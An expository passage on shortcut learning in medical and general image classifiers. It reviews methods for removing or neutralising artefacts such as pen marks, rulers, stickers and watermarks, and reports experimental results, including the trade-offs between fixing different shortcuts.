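For pathology slides, *Rapid Artefact Removal and H&E-Stained Tissue Segmentation* separates tissue from pen by colour. The usual stain turns tissue pink and purple, so its pixels have more red and more blue than green. The software computes

T = max(R − G, 0) × max(B − G, 0)

for each pixel, where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 1. A purple pixel with values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, while green, blue or black pen usually gets zero. The software then keeps the pixels above an automatically chosen threshold. On 30 slides with pen marks or scanning artefacts, it kept all the tissue and removed every artefact from 29. It failed on the slide with pink pen.

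The rule needs no training, but it discards the tissue under the ink. Alternatively, a network can learn to find pen marks, though this is harder than finding tissue. Lucassen and colleagues trained one that had an average Dice coefficient of 91.2% for pen marks and 98.1% for tissue.

### When the repair leaves its own trace

When Maron's group replaced the software's outlines of the lesions in the Portuguese images with ones drawn by a dermatologist, the balanced accuracy of the ISIC classifier fell from 86.4% to 76.1%. An expert's outline should not make a lesion harder to classify. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the software's outlines, such as their smoothness or how much skin they included.

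A trace like this becomes a shortcut if it is more common in one class. In the invented collection of 500 melanomas and 500 moles, painting over the ink would leave a repaired patch on 150 melanomas and 15 moles. If a network can detect the patch, it multiplies the odds of melanoma by 13.9, as the ink did. Repairing a random area on 135 of the clean moles would make the patches equally common in both classes.

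*CAMEO* takes a similar precaution and edits both classes in the same way. It keeps the lesion in each training image and replaces the surrounding skin with synthetic skin of another tone, so that the classifier cannot rely on the background. It locates the lesion without hand-drawn outlines by computing heat maps from an existing classifier and treating the highest-scoring region as the lesion.

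The heat maps also highlighted the ruler in the upper right corner of HAM10000 images. A mask built from them would have marked the ruler as part of the lesion, and the program would have copied it into every new training image while changing the skin around it. The researchers therefore set the heat-map scores to zero in the corner formed by the top 30% and right 40% of the image. This works because they knew where the ruler was, but it would not exclude a ruler on the left, or ink, from the mask.

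The replacement background can also become a shortcut. An early version of the method used a single flat colour, and its classifier was 78.7% accurate on ordinary test images but 56.4% (chance was 50%) when the researchers put synthetic skin behind the same lesions. The final version, with textured skin and several other changes, scored 83.6% and 81.0% on the same two tests. Over five training runs, it reduced the average accuracy lost when the background changed, from 8.2 points to 2.1. Random backgrounds that did not imitate skin tones worked about as well, so variety seems to matter more than the particular colours. None of these tests measured how much the classifier relied on the ruler.

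### Erasing a mark that nobody has identified

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, tried to remove marks without knowing what they look like. They put a second network, which they call a lens, in front of the classifier. For each pixel, the lens computes

new pixel = A × R + (1 − A) × old pixel,

where R is a replacement and A, between 0 and 1, is how much of it to use. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors and the lens to increase them. The lens incurs a penalty if it changes more than a set share of the image, so its best option is usually to erase something small that strongly predicts the label.

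In an experiment on grey pictures of geese and pelicans, marks that revealed the class were added to the training pictures. A classifier trained without marks was 78.9% accurate on clean test pictures. Training with a logo lowered accuracy to 51.9%, and the lens raised it to 74.1%, although with only three runs the margin of error was nine points. For a watermark across the whole picture, the lens raised accuracy only from 52.4% to 61.0%.

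The developer must therefore know roughly how large the mark is. In a test where the position of a dot revealed the class, the best limit on changes was about 2.5% of the image, roughly the area of the dot, and a much higher limit damaged the pictures. The researchers found that value by comparing accuracy on clean images, which a developer who has not identified the mark may not have. On real chest X-rays, the lens erased text and markers, and the classifier's heat maps shifted towards the lungs. But the researchers had no unmarked test set, so they could not tell whether the diagnoses improved. A small tumour is also a small, highly predictive part of an image, and nothing in the method prevents the lens from erasing it.

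### Changing which training images have the mark

Deleting all the marked images removes the association too, but in the invented collection it would also remove 30% of the melanomas and everything else the classifier could learn from those images. The classifier would also never learn to ignore ink, so it might still mistake a violet stain for pigment.

Adding the mark to images in the other class keeps all the images. If the developer adds ink to 135 randomly chosen clean moles, ink appears on 150 images in each class and the odds ratio becomes 1. Ink then no longer helps to predict the label, so training should no longer strengthen the weights that connect it to melanoma. But the added ink must look real. Yao and colleagues added artificial calipers to ultrasound crops without nodules, and their network still missed many nodules once the real calipers were gone.

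Li and colleagues took the watermark that ImageNet classifiers associate with cartons, laid it over training pictures at random, and retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50. After retraining, the watermark lowered accuracy by 5.8 points instead of 25.4, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed (76.4% before, 76.3% after). Adding the watermark still made the network recognise seven more of the 50 test cartons, compared with 15 more before retraining.

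Rebalancing changes how often the network sees each combination of class and mark, or how much each combination counts. The developer could count each inked mole ten times and each clean mole 0.72 times, so that ink is as common among the moles as among the melanomas. But 15 photographs would then provide 30% of the evidence about moles, and a network can memorise 15 photographs. Discarding images until every combination is the size of the smallest would leave only 60 of the 1,000.

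Cutting training data this way lowered accuracy on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that Li and colleagues built to test shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In 0.25% of the training pictures, neither matches. Discarding pictures until all the combinations were equally common made the network much less dependent on both shortcuts, but accuracy on pictures with the original mix fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

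Adding a mark requires knowing what it looks like. Rebalancing requires a record of which images have it, which is harder to get for a large collection. Some methods try to infer this record from the network's early mistakes or from how quickly it learns each image. Li and colleagues tried four such methods on ImageNet, and none helped with the watermark. Accuracy fell by 26.2 to 33.5 points with these methods, compared with 25.4 points with ordinary training.

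### Penalising the use of coloured stickers

In one ISIC collection, about half of the benign images show a coloured sticker on the skin and none of the malignant ones do. A network trained on these images learns that a sticker means "benign". Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, kept the images as they were and changed what the training algorithm minimises. In simplified form, their measure is

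total error = prediction error + λ × Σ |β − target|.

Here β is the sticker's contribution to the model's output, and its target is zero. The sum covers all the stickers, and λ sets the penalty's weight. To compute β, the method splits the numbers in each layer into a part from the sticker and a part from everything else, and carries both through to the output. The penalty raises the total error of a network that uses the stickers, even if its answers are right.

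Removing the stickers requires locating them first. The researchers used software that divides a picture into regions of similar colour, then selected the regions that differed strongly from light skin. That rule would need to change for patients with darker skin.

They compared four ways of training, using F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity, as well as the AUC:

| Training | AUC, images without stickers | F1, images without stickers | AUC, all images |
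|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, after deleting images with stickers | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Penalty on β | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Older penalty on gradients | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The penalty gave the best results, but deleting the images with stickers gave more than half of the improvement in F1 with much less work. The older method penalises the output's sensitivity to small changes in the sticker's pixels. It needed so much memory that the researchers could not try many settings, so it might score higher than 0.75 with more tuning.

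The test omits the most important case, a melanoma with a sticker beside it, because the collection has no malignant images with stickers. The danger of this shortcut is that the sticker makes the network call the melanoma benign. Pasting stickers onto the images of melanomas would have shown how many cancers each network misses because of them.

Experiments with handwritten digits suggest that penalties work best when the mark is separate from the object. When a grey patch in a corner indicated the digit, the penalty on β raised test accuracy from 60.1% to 97.2%, and the older penalty raised it to 99.0%. When the digit's colour indicated which digit it was and the test set had the colours reversed, the penalty on β raised accuracy from 0.2% to only 31.0%, and the older penalty did not help. Penalties may therefore work better for ink beside a mole, which resembles the corner patch, than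 for ink across a mole, which is closer to the coloured digit.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) raises the more basic objection that a network could satisfy a penalty on its explanations and still use the mark. Other researchers have shown that a model can be altered so that its heat maps become arbitrary while its predictions stay the same. A paired-image test after training would reveal whether the network still uses the mark.

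### Learning from X-rays and reports together

A label such as "pneumonia" gives one fact about an X-ray, while a radiologist's report describes much more. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) tested whether training on reports makes a network less dependent on marks. They assigned a different symbol to each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart, and added symbols to 90% of their training X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. On 90% of the marked X-rays, the symbols matched the findings that were present, and on the rest they matched the findings that were absent.

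One network learned from the labels. Another learned to match each X-ray to its report, as CLIP does with pictures and captions. The researchers then trained both further on about 2,200 labelled X-rays without symbols from CheXpert. For the hardest test, they put a finding's symbol only on X-rays that did not show the finding:

| Network | AUC without symbols | AUC with misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|
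| Labels | 0.872 | 0.001 |
| Labels, then clean X-rays | 0.814 | 0.012 |
| Reports | 0.686 | 0.165 |
| Reports, then clean X-rays | 0.804 | 0.648 |

Learning from reports did not prevent the shortcut, since an AUC of 0.165 is far below chance. But the network that had learned from reports became much less dependent on the symbols after the clean training, while the other network barely changed. The report-trained network still did worse than a similar network that had never seen symbols, which scored 0.819 on the misleading X-rays.

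Clean training failed for the label-trained network because an image without a mark does not change the weights that respond only to the mark, so those weights could stay as they were. The label-trained network also kept its old output layer, which already connected symbols to findings, while the report-trained network got a new output layer for the clean X-rays. The new layer may account for part of the report-trained network's advantage. Giving both networks a new output layer would show whether it does.

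### Suppressing the mark inside a trained network

Bykov and colleagues reduced the effect of Chinese watermarks on a new classifier by ignoring the 0.5% of a pretrained network's features that responded most strongly to them. Ignoring up to 10% of the features had no significant effect on accuracy, which suggests that the network has many other features for recognising objects. The method takes little computation because the developer retrains only the last layer. But ranking the features requires pictures with and without the watermark, so the developer must know which mark to look for. As with ImageNet's own classes, the researchers measured how sensitive the outputs were to the watermark, not how many answers were wrong.

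Anders and colleagues proposed two methods that look for a direction in the network's internal numbers instead of single features. Both methods find this direction much as TCAV does, from images with and without the mark, and scale it to length 1 to get v.

In the method that needs no retraining, an extra step in the network replaces each list of internal numbers x with

x′ = x − (v · x)v + (v · z)v,

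where z is the average for unmarked images. This removes whatever x contains along v and puts in the amount found in an ordinary unmarked image. Suppose that the first of two internal numbers measures ink and the second measures lesion structure. An inked mole has the values (5, 2), and unmarked images average 1 for ink. The new values are (1, 2), so the later layers get the lesion's structure with an ordinary amount of ink.

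The example works because ink and lesion structure have separate axes. Anders and colleagues call it a strong assumption that all other concepts are at right angles to v. If the network represents violet ink and dark pigment in partly the same direction, the step also removes some information about the lesion.

In their other method, Anders and colleagues add the mark to images of other classes, either in the pixels or along v inside the network, and continue training. This is the same remedy as adding ink to moles, but the developer does not have to paint realistic ink. They applied their framework to ImageNet, a collection of faces and ISIC 2019, and report that it significantly reduced reliance on such artefacts. Chormai and colleagues later used a related idea to correct the "carton" score.

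### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

Photographs usually contain several shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another, which they compare to the game Whac-A-Mole. Their clearest evidence comes from UrbanCars, where accuracy after ordinary training fell by 14.6 points when only the background was wrong and by 11.3 when only the second object was wrong. When they equalised the training groups using only the background labels, the loss from a wrong background disappeared, but the loss from a wrong object grew to 36.4 points. Using only the object labels increased the loss from a wrong background to 60.2 points.

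The evidence on ImageNet is weaker. The watermark increased the number of correctly classified carton pictures by 18 instead of 15 after training on pictures with altered textures or backgrounds. Its effect on overall accuracy hardly changed.

Li and colleagues train a separate last layer for each kind of shortcut, one on pictures with added watermarks, another on pictures with altered backgrounds, and so on. A further layer estimates which kind of change a new picture resembles and weights the other layers' outputs to match. On UrbanCars, the accuracy losses fell to 2.1 points for a wrong background, 2.7 for a wrong object and 5.9 for both, compared with 69.2 for both under ordinary training. The developer doesn't need to know which images contain which shortcut, but does need a complete list of the kinds of shortcut and a way to alter each one.

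Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with an additive rule. In a simplified linear model, the classifier is right if

core feature + helpful shortcuts − misleading shortcuts > 0.

Training a model to ignore a watermark can make some pictures harder to classify while correcting errors on others. Suppose a bird's shape counts for 5, the background for 4 and the watermark for 3, and the model classifies the bird correctly when the total is positive. If only the background is misleading, the total is 5 − 4 + 3 = 4. Ignoring the watermark lowers the total to 1, so the model may now misclassify a slightly unclear bird. If the background and watermark are both misleading, ignoring the watermark raises the total from −2 to 1, and the model classifies the bird correctly.

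Alavi tested this by pasting birds onto photographs of land and water and adding a half-transparent watermark. In training, the background matched the kind of bird 95% of the time and the watermark did so 90% of the time. To treat a shortcut, Alavi varied it at random during training:

| Shortcut treated | Accuracy, only background misleading | Accuracy, only watermark misleading | Accuracy, worst group |
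|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Treating only the watermark lowered accuracy on the pictures with a misleading background by 5.7 points, but it raised accuracy in the worst group by 19.3 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on which pictures the user has. The loss can be much larger with more shortcuts. In a test with cats, dogs and eight artificial shortcuts, treating four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the other four were misleading.

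Alavi's procedure, Peel, starts with a list of possible edits, such as swapping the background or removing a watermark. It measures how much each edit changes the model's output compared with harmless edits, checks a sample of the edited pictures for damage to the bird, and retrains the model on the acceptable ones. It repeats these steps until no edit has an unusual effect. With exact edits, it reached 98.2% accuracy in the worst group, the same as treating both known shortcuts.

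Retraining only the last layer in this way reached 95.7%, so the pretrained network already had good features for the birds. The same method failed in a similar test with four shortcuts, which used a network trained from scratch. It reached only 19.0% in the worst group, compared with 71.3% when Peel retrained the whole network. Before retraining, the network had hardly learned to recognise cats and dogs, and a new last layer could not supply the missing features.

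Checking the edits is essential. When Alavi treated only the background and let 5% of the edited pictures show the wrong kind of bird under the old label, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had assembled the pictures from separate parts, so exact edits were possible. In another version of Peel, language models proposed shortcuts based on the classifier's mistakes, and an image generator made the edits. This version reached only 78.9%. The generator rarely damaged the birds, but only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits in these experiments actually changed the background.
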